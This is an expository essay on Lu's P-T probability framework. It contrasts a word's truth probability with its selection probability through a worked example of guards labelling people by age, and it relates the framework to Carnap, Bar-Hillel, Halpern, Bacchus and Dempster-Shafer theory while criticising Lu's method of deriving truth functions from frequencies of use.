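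The degree of truth of "A and B" can be calculated from the degrees of A and B alone, but the probabilities of two events are not enough to calculate the probability that both occur, as the age bands showed earlier. Dubois and Prade show that a theory of belief without this distinction either reduces to true and false or can express very little.

This problem does not arise for degrees of truth. If Ann is elderly to degree 1/2, then on Zadeh's rules "Ann is elderly and not elderly" is also true to degree 1/2, which some people find a reasonable description of a borderline case. If 0.9 is a degree of truth, then, we can calculate the degree of "elderly and tall" from the degrees of the two words. If it is the probability that a speaker says yes, we also need to know how often people who say yes to one word say yes to the other.

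## Can a statement's probability of being true differ from its frequency of use?

Speakers usually have to choose between words, unless they are only answering yes or no about a single word. Someone who describes a 70-year-old as "elderly" passes over "adult", which is also true. In *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning*, Lu therefore gives every label two probabilities, one for how often it is true and one for how often people select it.

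### Ten thousand people at a door

In Lu's example, 10,000 people go through a door. Guards judge whether each person is an adult and say yes 7,000 times, so the truth probability of "adult" is 0.7. If the guards instead must give each person exactly one label from "child", "youth", "middle-aged", "elderly" and "adult", they may call only 1,000 people "adult", and its selection probability is then 0.1. The other 6,000 adults get different labels, although "adult" is still true of them.

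Lu gives figures only for "adult". The other figures in the table are invented and based on the age structure of our population. "Child", "youth" and "middle-aged" are each true of exactly one age band, and "elderly" keeps its degrees of 0.2 and 0.9.

| Label | 0–17 | 18–39 | 40–64 | 65+ | Selection probability, P | Truth probability, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
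| Youth | 0 | 2,600 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Middle-aged | 0 | 0 | 2,100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Elderly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,300 | 0.13 | 0.185 |
| Adult | 0 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1 | 1.735 |

Each person adds 1/10,000 to the selection probability of only one label, but can add to the truth probability of several. A 20-year-old adds to the truth probability of both "youth" and "adult", whichever word the guard says.

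Lu writes X for the case that comes up and Y for the label that someone selects. The two probabilities of a label y are then

P(y) = the probability that Y = y,

T(y) = the probability that X belongs to the set that y names.

If the set is fuzzy, T(y) is Zadeh's average. With T(y|x) for the degree to which y is true of x,

T(y) = sum of P(x) × T(y|x).

T is also the frequency of truths that Reichenbach counted. Lu credits Popper, who criticized Reichenbach's theory, with noticing that a hypothesis has a second probability.

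*A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (Lu, 2025) restates the same framework in four steps. It starts with Shannon's probabilities for cases and labels, then adds Kolmogorov's probabilities for sets of cases, written as T. The third step pairs each set with exactly one label, and the fourth lets the sets be fuzzy.

The one-to-one pairing excludes synonyms, but none of the calculations requires it to be one-to-one. "Grown-up" and "adult" name the same set, so both have a truth probability of 0.70, but the guards may say one far more often than the other. Two words with the same meaning can therefore have different values of P, which is the simplest proof that P does not depend on meaning alone.

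Kolmogorov's system can handle both probabilities at once, because being true and being said are two ordinary events in one probability space. Lu argues that it can't, because it uses the letter P for everything, but this objection applies only to the notation. Anyone who writes "P(adult)" for both probabilities will confuse them, and writing T for the probability of being true prevents that.

### How the two numbers behave

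Selection probabilities add up to 1 because the guards give each person exactly one label, but truth probabilities can add up to more or less than 1. In *Using the Semantic Information G Measure to Explain and Extend Rate-Distortion Functions*, Lu (2021) uses the labels "non-adult", "youth", "adult" and "elder". The truth probabilities of "non-adult" and "adult" already add up to 1, so the other two labels push the total above 1. If "child" and "elderly" were the only labels in our population, the total would be 0.485.

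Entailment also constrains the truth probability but not the selection probability. "Elderly" entails "adult", so the truth probability of "adult" must be at least as high as that of "elderly", and it is 0.70 compared with 0.185. The selection probability of "adult" is lower, at 0.10 compared with 0.13. The guards can reasonably say "adult" less often because they usually have a more specific word.

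"Or" also works differently for the two kinds of probability. The truth probability of "child or adult" is 0.30 + 0.70 = 1. By the addition rule, the probability that a guard says "child" or says "adult" is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. But the probability that a guard says the whole phrase "child or adult" is 0, because it is not one of the five labels. Adding the selection probabilities of the parts therefore does not give the selection probability of a compound phrase.

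Changing the vocabulary affects only the selection probability, P. If the guards lose the words "youth", "middle-aged" and "elderly", they have to call every adult "adult", so the word's selection probability rises from 0.10 to 0.70 while its truth probability stays at 0.70. Changing the population normally affects both probabilities. Lu notes that the truth probability of "adult" must differ between the door of a school and the door of a hospital.

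Lu also says that a label's truth probability is generally larger than its selection probability. It cannot be smaller if the label has a sharp meaning and the guards use it only where it is true, because the people they call "adult" are then some or all of the adults. Vague words can be exceptions. If the guards called everyone aged 40 or over "elderly", the word's selection probability would be 0.40, but its truth probability would still be 0.185. Exceptions can also occur when speakers are mistaken or polite. For example, a shop assistant who calls every customer "young" gives the word a selection probability of 1, even if few of them are young.

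The low selection probability of a tautology such as "adult or not an adult" depends on what speakers want. A guard who cared only about never being wrong could use this phrase, if it were available, for all ten thousand people, which would give it a selection probability of 1.

### When the two agree

According to Lu, P and T are equal for every label only if exactly one label is true of each case and speakers always select the correct label. If the guards use only "adult" and "not an adult" and make no mistakes, both probabilities are 0.70 for "adult" and 0.30 for "not an adult".

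The two probabilities can differ when labels overlap, so that more than one is true of the same person. Suppose "elderly" means exactly 65 or over, and the guards correctly use the four labels "child", "youth", "middle-aged" and "elderly". The two probabilities then agree at 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. Adding a fifth label, "adult", which is true of everyone except the children, breaks the agreement even if every label the guards use is still true. Each time they say "adult", they lower the selection probability of one of the other labels, and each time they use another label for an adult, they keep the selection probability of "adult" below 0.70, its probability of being true.

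The two probabilities can also differ when the labels leave a gap. If the guards have only "child", "youth" and "elderly", no label fits the 2,500 people aged 40 to 64. Suppose the guards say nothing about these people, and we count only the 7,500 times they use a label. The selection probability of "child" is then 3,000/7,500, or 0.40, while its truth probability is still 0.30. Counting silence as a fourth label that means "none of these" would make the two probabilities equal again.

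The second condition fails if the guards go back to "adult" and "not an adult" but mistake 700 of the 7,000 adults for children. They then say "adult" 6,300 times, so P is 0.63 and T is 0.70.

If they also mistake 700 of the 3,000 children for adults, they say "adult" 7,000 times again, and P equals T even though they mislabelled 1,400 people. Lu's word "only" is therefore too strong. The two conditions guarantee that the probabilities agree, but errors that cancel out can also make them agree.

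The two probabilities can also be equal when the words are vague. Suppose the guards choose between "elderly" and "not elderly", and say "elderly" of 20% of the people aged 40 to 64 and 90% of those aged 65 or over. They say it 500 + 1,350 = 1,850 times, so its selection probability is 0.185, the same as its truth probability. The two match because each person's degrees of membership in the two fuzzy sets add up to 1, even though the sets overlap, and the guards use the labels in the same proportions.

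Lu thinks many researchers do not distinguish the two probabilities because they assume that both conditions always hold, and adds that they rarely mention the second. The assumption is harmless in the standard examples of probability theory. Each throw of a die has exactly one of six results, and if an honest observer records them, "six" is true as often as it appears in the record. But in ordinary descriptions of people, many words are true of the same person, and the speaker picks one.

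### What a true word tells us about a case

If all we know about a person is that a word is true of them, we can use its truth function to work out how probable each age is. Lu's prediction rule is

P(x | y is true) = P(x) × T(y|x) / T(y).

Lu notes that Dubois and Prade had mentioned a similar formula, proposed by S. F. Thomas and M. R. Civanlar. For "elderly" in our population, the rule again gives 27% for people aged 40 to 64 and 73% for those 65 or over.

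The same truth function can be used with another population. Suppose that at a hospital door the four age bands make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the people. The truth probability of "elderly" is then

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.42,

and the rule gives 0.06/0.42, or 14%, for people aged 40 to 64 and 0.36/0.42, or 86%, for those aged 65 or over. The word has the same meaning at both doors, but it leads to different expectations.

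The rule also works for measuring instruments. In Lu's example, a satellite navigation device on a train shows a position slightly off the track. We can read the pointer as the statement "the train is about here", which is fully true at the point shown and less true further away. The train can only be on the track, so P(x) is 0 everywhere else. If the train is equally likely to be anywhere along a straight track, then under the rule its most likely position is the point on the track closest to the pointer. People looking at the map draw the same conclusion without calculating.

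Lu requires the highest value of a truth function to be 1, but the highest degree of "elderly" in our example is 0.9. Rescaling the degrees so that the highest is 1 would change T but not the predictions, because the scaling factor cancels out.

Hearing someone use a word can support a different conclusion from learning that the word is true. In the table, everyone the guards called "elderly" was 65 or over. Someone who knows the guards' habits and hears one of them call a person "elderly" should therefore give a probability of 100%, not 73%, that the person is 65 or over. For "adult", the two kinds of evidence happen to lead to similar conclusions.

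| Age band | If "adult" is true | If a guard says "adult" |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 43% | 40% |
| 40–64 | 36% | 40% |
| 65+ | 21% | 20% |

The right-hand column comes from the ordinary form of Bayes's rule, which uses P(y|x), the probability that a guard who sees a person of age x says y, instead of T(y|x). This form is better for a listener who has watched these guards at work. Lu's rule needs less information, because knowing what "adult" means is enough, and it is unaffected by changes in the rest of the vocabulary. If the guards lost their other words for adults, the probability that they call a 30-year-old "adult" would rise from 0.13 to 1, but "adult" would be just as true of a 30-year-old as before.

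### Surprise and content

The choice between P and T also decides how much information a word carries. Shannon's theory of communication measures it with P. Bar-Hillel's *An Examination of Information Theory* (1955) opens with the kind of task the theory serves. Someone writes "I love you" on a sheet of paper and wants a person 3,000 miles away to know it soon and at low cost. A company that sends many messages can save money by giving short codes to common ones and longer codes to rare ones. The ideal length of the code for y is

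−log₂ P(y) bits,

which also measures how surprising the message is. For "adult", with P at 0.10, it is 3.32 bits. The figure would be the same if the guards agreed to say "blip" instead.

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) proposed a different measure, by which a sentence carries more information the more possibilities it excludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* calls theirs the first theory of this kind worked out in detail. Their example is a census of three people, a, b and c, which records whether each person is male or female and young or old. There are four kinds of person, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 state descriptions. "a is a young male and b is a young female" is compatible with 4 of them, one for each kind of person c might be, and excludes the other 60.

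They gave two measures of this content, both based on m, the logical probability of a sentence before any evidence. The first, cont, is 1 − m, the total weight of the state descriptions that the sentence excludes. The second, inf, is log₂(1/m), which has the same form as Shannon's measure. If all state descriptions have equal weight, the sentence about a and b has m = 4/64, so cont is 0.94 and inf is 4 bits.

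Cont and inf add up under different conditions. "a is female" and "b is young" each exclude half of the state descriptions, so each has a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1 bit. Together they exclude three quarters, for a cont of 0.75 and an inf of 2 bits. Adding the separate cont values gives too high a total because it double-counts the cases where a is male and b is old, which both sentences exclude. The inf values add up correctly because, when the state descriptions have equal weights, the truth of one sentence doesn't affect the probability of the other.

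If we put T in place of m in the second measure, the content of "adult" is −log₂ 0.70, or 0.51 bits.

| Label | P | Surprise in bits | T | Content in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Elderly | 0.13 | 2.94 | 0.185 | 2.43 |
| Child | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.30 | 1.74 |

"Adult" is the most surprising of these words but has the least content. It rules out only the 30% of the population who are children, but someone who mistook its surprise for its content would think it narrows the population to a tenth.

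Carnap and Bar-Hillel warned against drawing conclusions about meaning from Shannon's theory, which deliberately left meaning out. They quoted Shannon's statement that the meaning of messages is "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and complained that others did not always keep to this restriction, which led to "many misapplications".

The warning applies to surprise, but Shannon's theory can also measure how much information a message gives about something else. For a person of age x, that amount is log₂[P(y|x)/P(y)]. The guards call 400 of the 3,000 people aged 18 to 39 "adult", so P(y|x) is 0.133, and hearing the word provides log₂(0.133/0.10), or 0.42 bits, about such a person's age. The other 2.91 bits of surprise come from not knowing which word a guard will pick for someone of that age. Averaged over everyone the guards call "adult", the information about age is 0.52 bits, almost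 the same as the 0.51 bits of content. The two amounts would differ more if the guards had used "adult" mainly for one age group.

### False words and contradictions

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures give a false sentence as much information as a true one with the same logical probability. They accepted this because they were measuring how much a sentence asserts, not how much anyone learns from it. On their account, a contradiction, which they called "too informative to be true", has the most information because it excludes every state description.

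Many people have found this hard to accept, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi called it the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. He developed a theory meant to remove the paradox by using a measure of distance. Coghill (2025) argues in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* that this theory does not succeed either.

Lu's solution is to compare the word with the case it describes. The information that y conveys about x is

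log₂[T(y|x) / T(y)].

If y is fully true of x, this equals the content of y, so "adult" conveys 0.51 bits about any adult. "Elderly" conveys log₂(0.9/0.185), or 2.28 bits, about a 70-year-old but only 0.11 bits about a 50-year-old. By the prediction rule, the same formula measures how much the word raises the probability of the right answer. "Elderly" raises the probability that the person is 65 or over from 0.15 to 0.73, and log₂(0.73/0.15) is again about 2.28.

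A false word conveys negative information because it makes the truth seem less likely. The loss is infinite for a sharp word such as "adult", which is true of a child to degree 0, so a listener who fully believes it gives the child's actual age a probability of 0. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* allows for some doubt by mixing the word's truth function with that of a tautology. If the tautology gets a weight of 0.1, "adult" is true of an adult to degree 1 and of a child to degree 0.1, and T rises to 0.73. The word then conveys 0.45 bits about an adult and −2.87 bits about a child. Doubt therefore slightly reduces the information gained from a true word but keeps the loss from a false one finite.

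Lu states that neither a tautology nor a contradiction conveys information. The formula gives this result for a tautology, since log₂(1/1) is 0, but it is undefined for a contradiction because it requires dividing 0 by 0. A word that is true of everybody to the same degree conveys 0 bits, however small that degree is, so we can reach Lu's value by treating a contradiction as the limit as the degree approaches 0. This convention is reasonable but does not follow from the definition.

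The measure also helps explain why the guards so rarely say "adult". Lu proposes that a speaker should choose the label that conveys the most information about the case. For a 30-year-old, "youth" conveys 1.74 bits and "adult" 0.51. For a 50-year-old, "middle-aged" conveys 2 bits. Guards who followed this rule and knew everyone's age would never say "adult". The 1,000 people they do call "adult" might be those whose age is hard to judge. The rule also favours risky forecasts over safe ones. A forecaster who wants only to be right as often as possible can predict no earthquake every week, but Lu calls such predictions meaningless.

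Measuring content with T makes it depend on the population. At the door of a school where only a quarter of the people are adults, a true use of "adult" carries 2 bits instead of 0.51. With Carnap's m, in a language whose only basic predicate is "adult", the sentence "Ann is an adult" carries 1 bit whatever the population, because m is 1/2 before anyone has counted the people. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (2026) still bases its measure of information on a logical probability like Carnap's. Any rational agent can calculate this probability from the structure of the language and the chosen inductive method, but would also need data on the people who go through the door to calculate T.

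## Are truth and use Carnap's two senses under other names?

Truth probability and selection probability are both probability2 by Carnap's own criteria, although Lu's names for them suggest that truth probability is probability1. At Lu's door, "adult" is true of 70% of the people, and the guards choose the word for 10% of them. Lu calls the first number a logical probability and the second a statistical probability, names that people also use for Carnap's two concepts. *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning* also cites Carnap's distinction and agrees with Carnap and Popper that there are two different probabilities.

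### Two facts about a crowd

Carnap's criteria were whether a probability statement depends on facts and whether it concerns properties or sentences. "T('adult') = 0.70" depends on facts, since it is true at one door and false at the door of a school, and can't be derived from the meaning of "adult" alone. It relates the properties of being an adult and going through this door, without mentioning any particular person. "P('adult') = 0.10" is also factual and differs only in the first property, which is being labeled "adult" by the guards.

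T depends on meanings as well as on the population, because we have to know what "adult" means before we can count adults. The same is true of every factual sentence. If "adult" meant a person of 40 or over, T would be 0.40, and that would still be a fact about the population.

Some of Lu's remarks support this classification. Lu notes that T agrees with Reichenbach's frequency definition and, unlike Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, depends on how common the cases are. In Lu's example, "x is over 100 years old" covers more ages than "x is 20 years old" but has a lower truth probability because so few people live that long.

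Lu adds that a single proposition, such as "this swan is white", generally has only a truth value and no logical probability. Carnap's probability1, however, does apply to such propositions, given some evidence.

Lu's T and Carnap's m* also differ over laws. Under m*, the law that everything is F has probability 0 in an infinite world. Lu calls this result, which Popper also accepted, "bewildering", and defines T for the predicate without the word "all". Lu does write that "every x is white" has a logical probability when x is a swan, but the formula gives only the average truth of "x is white". T avoids Carnap's zero because it measures this average, which is the kind of frequency that Popper refused to accept as a law's probability.

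| | Belongs to | Depends on facts? | Do the values add up to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability1 | A hypothesis and a statement of evidence | No, only on meanings and a chosen measure | Yes, if exactly one of the hypotheses must be true |
| Probability2 | Two properties | Yes | Yes, if each thing has exactly one of the properties |
| T | A predicate in a population | Yes | Yes, if exactly one label is true of each case |
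| P(y) | A label in a population, given the speakers' habits | Yes | Yes, if each case gets exactly one label |

Lu uses the sum to distinguish the two kinds of probability, but the sum depends only on how many labels each person gets. If the guards had to give everyone two different labels, the selection probabilities would add up to 2.

### Choosing a person and choosing a world

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern drew a distinction much closer to Carnap's in *An analysis of first-order logics of probability* (1990). He described two logics, which Speranski and Grefenshtein define compactly in *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (2026).

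The first logic has a domain D of individuals, an interpretation that fixes which individuals each predicate is true of, and a distribution p that gives each individual a weight. The weights add up to 1. The probability of a predicate is then

μₓ(F(x)) = sum of p(d) over every individual d of which F is true.

The second logic adds a set of possible worlds, each with its own interpretation, and places the weights on the worlds instead. The probability of a sentence S is

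μ(S) = sum of p(w) over every world w in which S is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both with marbles. If a vase holds five black marbles and four white ones, all equally likely to be picked, the first logic gives "x is black" a probability of 5/9. In the example for the second logic, someone puts four black and four white marbles in a vase and then adds a last one, which is black in one possible world and white in another. If the two worlds are equally likely, "the last marble is black" has probability 1/2. This is not the share of black marbles in either world, which is 5/9 in one and 4/9 in the other.

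In the first logic, a sentence about a named individual can only have probability 1 or 0. "Ann is an adult" contains no variable x, so every individual counts towards the sum if the sentence is true, and none does if it is false. *Lp* (2013) notes that the same holds in a similar logic by the computer scientist Fahiem Bacchus. This matches Lu's remark that "this swan is white" has a truth value but no logical probability, and it is good evidence that T is a probability of Halpern's first kind.

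The second logic has the opposite limitation. Bacchus (2013), in *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds*, shows that probabilities of sentences can express degrees of belief but cannot easily express that more than 90% of birds fly. Giving "all birds fly" a probability above 0.9 doesn't work, because anyone who is certain that some bird cannot fly must give that sentence probability 0. Cheeseman had suggested requiring that, for every individual, the probability that it flies given that it is a bird is above 0.9. This fails as soon as we know of a single bird that cannot fly, even if we also know that it is an ostrich. The original claim is about a bird picked at random, which Bacchus distinguishes from a claim about every individual.

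Treating the claim as one about every x also has odd consequences. Suppose we are certain that all penguins are birds. For every individual, we assign a probability of at least 0.9 that it flies given that it is a bird, and at least 0.9 that it does not fly given that it is a penguin. Bacchus shows that rules of this kind limit how confident we can be that any particular animal is a penguin. If Tux is a penguin with probability q, then Tux is a bird that does not fly with probability at least 0.9q. The first rule limits that probability to 0.1, so q can be at most 1/9, even when we are looking at Tux in a zoo.

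The logics in these examples about birds and marbles apply equally well to Lu's guards. The domain is the 10,000 people, each with weight 1/10,000, and Ann is one of them. The last two columns give reasonable degrees of belief about Ann, based on the invented counts for the door.

| Predicate | Share of the 10,000 | Belief about Ann, given only that she is one of them | Belief about Ann, given also that she is 30 |
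|---|---|---|---|
| x is an adult | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| The guards call x "adult" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Lu's distinction is between the two rows, and Carnap's is between the first column of numbers and the other two. The two distinctions are independent, because for both truth and use one can ask for a frequency in the crowd or for the support that some evidence gives to a claim about Ann. Learning Ann's age changes both beliefs but neither frequency.

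Lu allows P(x) to be a frequency, a propensity or a subjective probability. T is an average weighted by P(x), so its interpretation follows that of P(x). If P(x) describes a detective's beliefs about Ann's age, T is the detective's degree of belief that she is an adult. If P(x) consists of degrees of confirmation, T is a degree of confirmation too. But the interpretation of P(y) also follows that of P(x) when someone calculates P(y) from P(x) and the guards' habits, so no choice of P(x) makes truth probability logical and selection probability statistical.

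### From a share to a belief

The numbers in the first two columns agree because nothing in the evidence distinguishes Ann from the rest of the crowd. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, derive this kind of agreement by giving every possible world the same weight and then discarding the worlds that conflict with the evidence. They trace the key ideas to Johnson and Carnap. To see how the method works, suppose we know only that exactly two of three people are adults.

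| World | Ann | Ben | Carl | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult | Adult | Child | 2/3 |
| 2 | Adult | Child | Adult | 2/3 |
| 3 | Child | Adult | Adult | 2/3 |

We find the share of adults by counting along a row, among the people in one world. We find the degree of belief that Ann is an adult by counting down her column, among the worlds, and it is also 2/3. According to Bacchus and colleagues, a statistical claim is true or false in a single world, while a degree of belief has meaning only for the whole set of worlds and their weights.

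If we give the first world a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, the degree of belief that Ann is an adult rises to 3/4, while the share is still 2/3 in every world. Jaeger (2013), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning About Probabilities*, points out more generally that in Halpern's and Bacchus's combined logics, we can choose the two sets of weights independently. Jaeger therefore connects them by assuming that, without specific information about an individual, our beliefs should follow the statistics.

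Carnap rejected equal weights on worlds because they prevent learning from a sample. They cause no trouble here, since the evidence already gives the share for the whole crowd. Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge that learning is important but concentrate on reasoning from statistics to individuals.

### Sets on both sides

*A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* also describes the difference between P and T as one between the probability of elements and the probability of a set. P(y) is P(Y = y), and T(y) is P(X ∈ θ), where θ is the set that y names and ∈ means "belongs to". But in Kolmogorov's theory, P(Y = y) is also the probability of a set.

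We can see which set it is by putting the people and the labels into one space. An outcome is then a pair, such as (18–39, "youth"). With four age bands and five labels, there are 20 pairs. The event that the guards say "adult" is the set of the four pairs with that label, and its probability is

0 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.10.

The event that "adult" is true is the set of the fifteen pairs with an age of 18 or over, and this set has probability 0.70. Three pairs belong to both sets. For a vague word such as "elderly", we can add a random threshold to each outcome, and the truth probability is again the probability of a set.

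The choice between the signs ∈ and = makes no difference either. In the invented figures, "youth" is true of exactly one age band, so its truth probability, 0.30, can be written as P(X ∈ {18–39}) or P(X = 18–39). If the signs marked two kinds of probability, this number would be of both kinds. A membership sign can also appear in a probability of use rather than truth, such as the probability that the guards say either "youth" or "adult", P(Y ∈ {"youth", "adult"}), which is 0.36.

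Halpern's two logics also measure sets, one measuring sets of individuals and the other sets of worlds. A reviewer of *An analysis of first-order logics of probability* found it "somehow unnatural" to speak of the probability of an individual, and preferred the proportion of one set that lies in another. For T("adult"), this is the proportion of the people at the door who are adults, which is almost word for word Carnap's definition of probability2.

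### A variable with sets as its values

Lu tries to connect T with Kolmogorov's theory by introducing a random variable Θ whose values are sets of outcomes. On this account, Θ = θ whenever the outcome X belongs to the set θ, and Kolmogorov's probability of θ is the probability that Θ = θ.

A fair coin shows that this cannot be right. The two outcomes, heads and tails, have four subsets, counting the empty set.

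| Set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 |
| {heads} | 1/2 |
| {tails} | 1/2 |
| {heads, tails} | 1 |

The probabilities add up to 2, but a random variable has exactly one value for each outcome, so the probabilities of its possible values must add up to 1. When the coin lands heads, the outcome belongs to both {heads} and {heads, tails}, so Θ would need two values at once. With n outcomes, each belongs to half of the 2ⁿ subsets, so the total is always 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 8 for the four age bands.

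A random variable can have sets as values, and there is one in the door example. Let Θ be the set named by the label that the guards choose. If they call someone "youth", the value of Θ is the set of people aged 18 to 39. Θ has exactly one value for each person, and the probability that this value is the set of adults is 0.10, which is the selection probability of "adult", not its truth probability.

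This version of Θ also helps with Lu's comparison to Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents evidence with a lower and an upper value instead of a single probability. The theory starts by giving sets weights, called masses, that add up to 1. The belief in a set is the total mass of the sets contained in it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. Lu identifies P(y) with the mass and says T is like the belief. We can check this with the door figures if we take "elderly" to mean exactly 65 or over, so that all the sets are crisp.

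| Label | Mass, P(y) | Belief | T | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Youth | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Middle-aged | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Elderly | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

T equals the belief for "child" and "adult" but is higher for the other three. Belief and plausibility are the lower and upper limits that someone could work out from the guards' records alone, knowing what the words mean and trusting that every label is true. The guards called 2,600 people "youth", so at least 26% of the crowd are aged 18 to 39. The 1,000 people they called "adult" might all be in that age range too, so the share could be as high as 36%. T is the actual share, 30%, and always lies between the two limits as long as everyone gets a true label.

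### What a second letter is good for

The best defence of Lu's notation is that it is useful in practice. For example, if "adult" is true of a person, Lu's prediction rule gives a probability of 0.30/0.70, or 43%, that the person is aged 18 to 39.

Someone who writes P("adult") for both of the word's probabilities might easily put the selection probability in the denominator. The result would be

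0.30 / 0.10 = 3,

which is impossible for a probability. Most mistakes of this kind are harder to notice, because the wrong answer usually lies between 0 and 1.

Some useful formulas also need both quantities. To measure how much information a label conveys on average, Lu uses

sum of P(x | y) × log₂[T(y|x) / T(y)].

Here P(x | y) describes the people the guards apply the label to, and the T terms describe how well the label fits them. With the fuzzy degrees of 0.2 and 0.9, "elderly" conveys 2.28 bits on average, because the guards use it only for people aged 65 or over. If half of the people they called "elderly" were between 40 and 64, the average would fall to about 1.20 bits, even with the same word meaning and population.

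For crisp labels, Kolmogorov's notation would give the same protection if one always wrote P(X ∈ θ) and P(Y = y) in full, but T is shorter and harder to misread. The name "logical probability" is less helpful, because a reader who knows Carnap's work will expect such a number to be the same at every door.

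## Can truth conditions be recovered from frequencies of use?

We might be able to work out whom the word "adult" is true of from how people use it, even though how often they say it doesn't measure how often it is true. Someone who has never seen a definition can work out roughly where adulthood begins by hearing the word applied to many people. Lu proposes a formula for this inference, so that statistics could supply the membership functions that experts usually set by judgement.

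### From use to truth

Lu's prediction rule multiplies P(x) by T(y|x)/T(y) to predict a person's age x from the fact that the word y is true. The ordinary form of Bayes's rule multiplies P(x) by P(y|x)/P(y) instead, and predicts age from the fact that a speaker chose y. Lu's key assumption is that the two predictions agree, which gives

T(y|x) = P(y|x) × T(y) / P(y).

The factor T(y)/P(y) is the same at every age, so truth has to be proportional to use.

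That still leaves the scale open, since multiplying P(y|x) by a constant does not change the prediction. Lu (2018), in *From Bayesian Inference to Logical Bayesian Inference*, fixes the scale by requiring the word to be fully true of at least one case. The estimated truth function is then

T(y|x) = P(y|x) / (the largest value of P(y|x) over all x).

Suppose the guards at the door call one adult in seven "adult", whatever the person's age, and never use the word for a child. The word's selection probability is 0.10. Dividing 1/7 by 1/7 gives each adult age band a truth value of 1, and children get 0. The average over the population is 0.70, which is the correct truth probability. The guards' sparing use of the word doesn't distort the result because it affects all adults equally.

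We can get the same answer without knowing how often the guards say "adult" by comparing the ages of the people they call "adult" with everyone's ages. People aged 18 to 39 make up 43% of those called "adult" and 30% of everyone, a ratio of 1.43. The ratio is the same for the other two adult bands, so all three get the same truth value, and 1/1.43 is again 0.70. Lu argues in *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning* that people can make this inference from two age distributions, but earlier theories of probability had no formula for it.

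The formula cannot recover a word's truth function if the word is not fully true of anyone. With our degrees of 0.2 and 0.9 for "elderly", it would return 0.22 and 1 even if the guards used the word in proportion to its truth.

### When other words compete

Suppose instead that the guards say "adult" of 20% of people aged 18 to 39, 12% of those aged 40 to 64 and 1 in 15 of those aged 65 or over, because "middle-aged" and "elderly" come to mind more readily when the person described is older. Among 10,000 people, they use the word 600 + 300 + 100 = 1,000 times, so its selection probability is still 0.10.

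| Age band | Share | Guards say "adult" | Estimated truth value | Correct truth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18–39 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 40–64 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 65+ | 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Average over the population | | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Each time the guards truthfully call a 70-year-old "elderly" instead of "adult", they lower the estimated truth value of "adult" for that age, although the word is just as true of 70-year-olds as before.

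The error matters when we use the estimate elsewhere. At the hospital door, where the four age bands make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the people, someone known to be an adult is 65 or over with probability 0.40/0.90, or 44%. The estimated truth function gives 26%, which is the correct figure for a listener who hears one of these guards say "adult" at the hospital, provided the guards have kept their habits. The formula has therefore recovered the evidence about age that the guards' choice of word provides, which is useful, but not the word's meaning.

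If the guards stop using the word "elderly" and call everyone aged 65 or over "adult", the formula lowers the truth value of "adult" for a 30-year-old from 1 to 0.20. Lu accepts that a truth function should not depend on the other labels, but the formula only rescales P(y|x), which does depend on them.

Lu's advice to choose the most informative label produces the same problem. *Semantic Channel and Shannon's Channel Mutually Match for Multi-Label Classification* (Lu, 2018) defines young people as those aged 15 to 35 and adults as those aged 18 or over. If 30% of people are young and 70% are adults, speakers who follow this advice will always call a 25-year-old "young" and use "adult" only for people over 35, so the formula makes "adult" mean "over 35".

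Lu describes a cycle in which choosing words and learning their meanings keep adjusting to each other, and uses it to explain how "old" comes to mean a higher age as people live longer. This is plausible for "old", whose boundary is vague. But the same cycle would make "adult" false of 25-year-olds, which contradicts Lu's own example of a 25-year-old who is both young and an adult.

### What the sample has to be like

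For the formula to apply, Lu requires that speakers use each label in a way that is "almost reasonable" and that there be enough examples of each label to give a smooth distribution. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* repeats the smoothness requirement. The paper on multi-label classification also requires both distributions to come from the same sample, with every possible example occurring at least once.

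The condition in that paper that matters most here is that the cases speakers label y must have the same distribution as the cases of which y is true. Our guards' sample fails this test, because 60% of the people they call "adult" are aged 18 to 39, compared with 43% of all adults. A larger sample would not help, because the guards' choices would be just as uneven.

When a sample is too small for the formula, Lu instead fits the smooth curve that makes the label convey the most information on average about the cases it labels. This method has the same weakness, because the average is highest when truth is proportional to use. For the people our guards call "adult", the average is 0.51 bits with the correct truth function and 0.62 bits with the incorrect one, so the method selects the incorrect one.

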